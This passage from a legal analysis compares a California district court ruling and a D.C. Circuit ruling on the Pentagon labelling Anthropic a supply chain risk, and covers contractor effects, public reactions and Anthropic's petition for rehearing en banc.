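| Could a hearing wait? | No; the Pentagon faced no emergency | Yes; it had to move quickly | Real disagreement |
| Did the skipped steps matter? | Yes | No; Anthropic got a later chance and lost | Partly different steps and events, partly real disagreement |

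The majority wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition in Section 3252. A well-meaning supplier can be a risk under Section 4713 but not under Section 3252, so both courts can be right about the definitions.

The courts also disagreed about speech partly because they were judging different actions. Lin reviewed a presidential order to the whole government and an attempt to cut Anthropic off from every military contractor, neither of which had much to do with a contract term. The majority reviewed only the Pentagon's refusal to have Claude in its own supply chain. Officials may have dropped Claude because of the contract and added the broader measures because they were angry at the company's publicity.

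But that does not fully reconcile the two rulings. Lin found that the government had also retaliated through the Section 3252 designation. Hegseth signed that designation alongside the one at issue in Washington, and both rested on the same Michael memo, so he can hardly have had a different motive for each.

Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's measures, so she required the government to prove that it would have acted the same way without that speech. The majority found no causal link and did not require that proof. On the designation alone, the majority's view of motive seems slightly more convincing, because Hegseth threatened to use the label two days before Amodei's public refusal. Lin's view is much more convincing on everything else the government did to the company.

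Lin's position on urgency is stronger, because the Pentagon controlled when it installed each new version of Claude. It might have needed to start looking for another supplier at once, but it could have done that while Anthropic wrote its reply.

These disagreements involve a question the Supreme Court has not clearly answered, which is what courts should do when an agency gives a security reason that may be a pretext. Just Security contrasted two of the Court's decisions: *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), in which the justices deferred to the president on national security, and the 2019 census case, in which they rejected an agency's contrived explanation. The Washington judges cited *Hawaii* when they refused the stay in April, and Lin relied on the census case in August. Just Security argued that courts should defer to the Pentagon's judgment that Claude was unfit for sensitive military work,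 but not to a designation used as punishment.

### What the two rulings allow

The loss in Washington matters more for Pentagon work than the win in California, because the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' Pentagon work without using Section 3252. Civilian agencies may buy from Anthropic again, and contractors may use Claude for their other customers.

Some contractors may stop using Claude altogether, though neither ruling requires it. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. The judges noted in April that the Pentagon had not forbidden contractors to use Claude on work for others, but companies with mostly military customers may find it cheaper to drop Claude than to keep proving where they use it.

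The exclusion has no end date. According to Bot Mutiny, WIRED expected it to remain in place indefinitely and thought both cases could face years of appeals.

### Reactions to the decision

Anthropic said it respectfully disagreed and was considering its options. According to Reuters, the company claimed the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business and damaged its reputation before a planned public offering.

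The technology trade association CCIA expressed concern the same day in *Tech Industry Concerned by DC Court Ruling in Pentagon Anthropic Dispute* (Jones, 2026). A week later, CCIA argued that the decision widened the range of conduct that counts as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain whether their own conduct qualifies. A contractor can check whether it has hidden malicious code in a product more easily than it can predict which of its ordinary product restrictions a future Secretary will consider intolerable.

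Supporters of the ruling stressed the military's freedom to choose its suppliers. In *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a ‘Supply Chain Risk’*, published on the conservative blog Legal Insurrection, Eastman (2026) wrote that the court had affirmed Hegseth's central point, that the Pentagon need not rely on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. Anthropic and Lin had both accepted that point. The ruling added the power to impose the same choice on every company doing Pentagon work, under a label that suggests sabotage.

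### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the three judges to reconsider or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case en banc. It argued that the majority's reading of the statute "confers virtually unchecked power on the Secretary (and others) over all contractors", even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive. It also objected that Hegseth had not given it the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* highlighted the company's warning that the decision exposes American businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

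Anthropic argued that a full rehearing was justified because the case raised "questions of exceptional importance" and the decision conflicted with Supreme Court precedent, the D.C. Circuit's own precedent and Lin's ruling. The conflict with Lin's ruling helps Anthropic least, because her decision does not bind an appeals court and the majority had taken care not to contradict her reading of Section 3252. A conflict with the D.C. Circuit's own cases would count for more, and the Hesai decision is an obvious candidate.

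A week later, more outside parties urged the full court to take the case. Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* named Leon Panetta, a former head of the CIA and the Pentagon, along with former security officials and Catholic theologians. Between them, they argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and agrees with Catholic teaching. The Pentagon told CNBC that it does not comment on pending litigation.

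A majority of the court's active judges would have to vote for a full rehearing, which is "not favored" under the federal rules. Morse nonetheless thought it likely, pointing to three major cases since 2018 in which the D.C. Circuit had reversed rulings that favored the executive. Those cases show that the full court is willing to step in, but they are weak evidence of the odds without a count of the similar rulings it left alone. Henderson's dissent probably helps Anthropic at least as much, because it gives the other judges a complete argument for siding with the company without relying on the Constitution.

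If the court grants a rehearing, it will normally cancel the September judgment and consider the case again. The designation would still apply in the meantime unless the judges also suspended it, which they have already declined to do once. If the court denies a rehearing, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

The petition was still pending in late November, and no government response or ruling appears to have become public by December 5.
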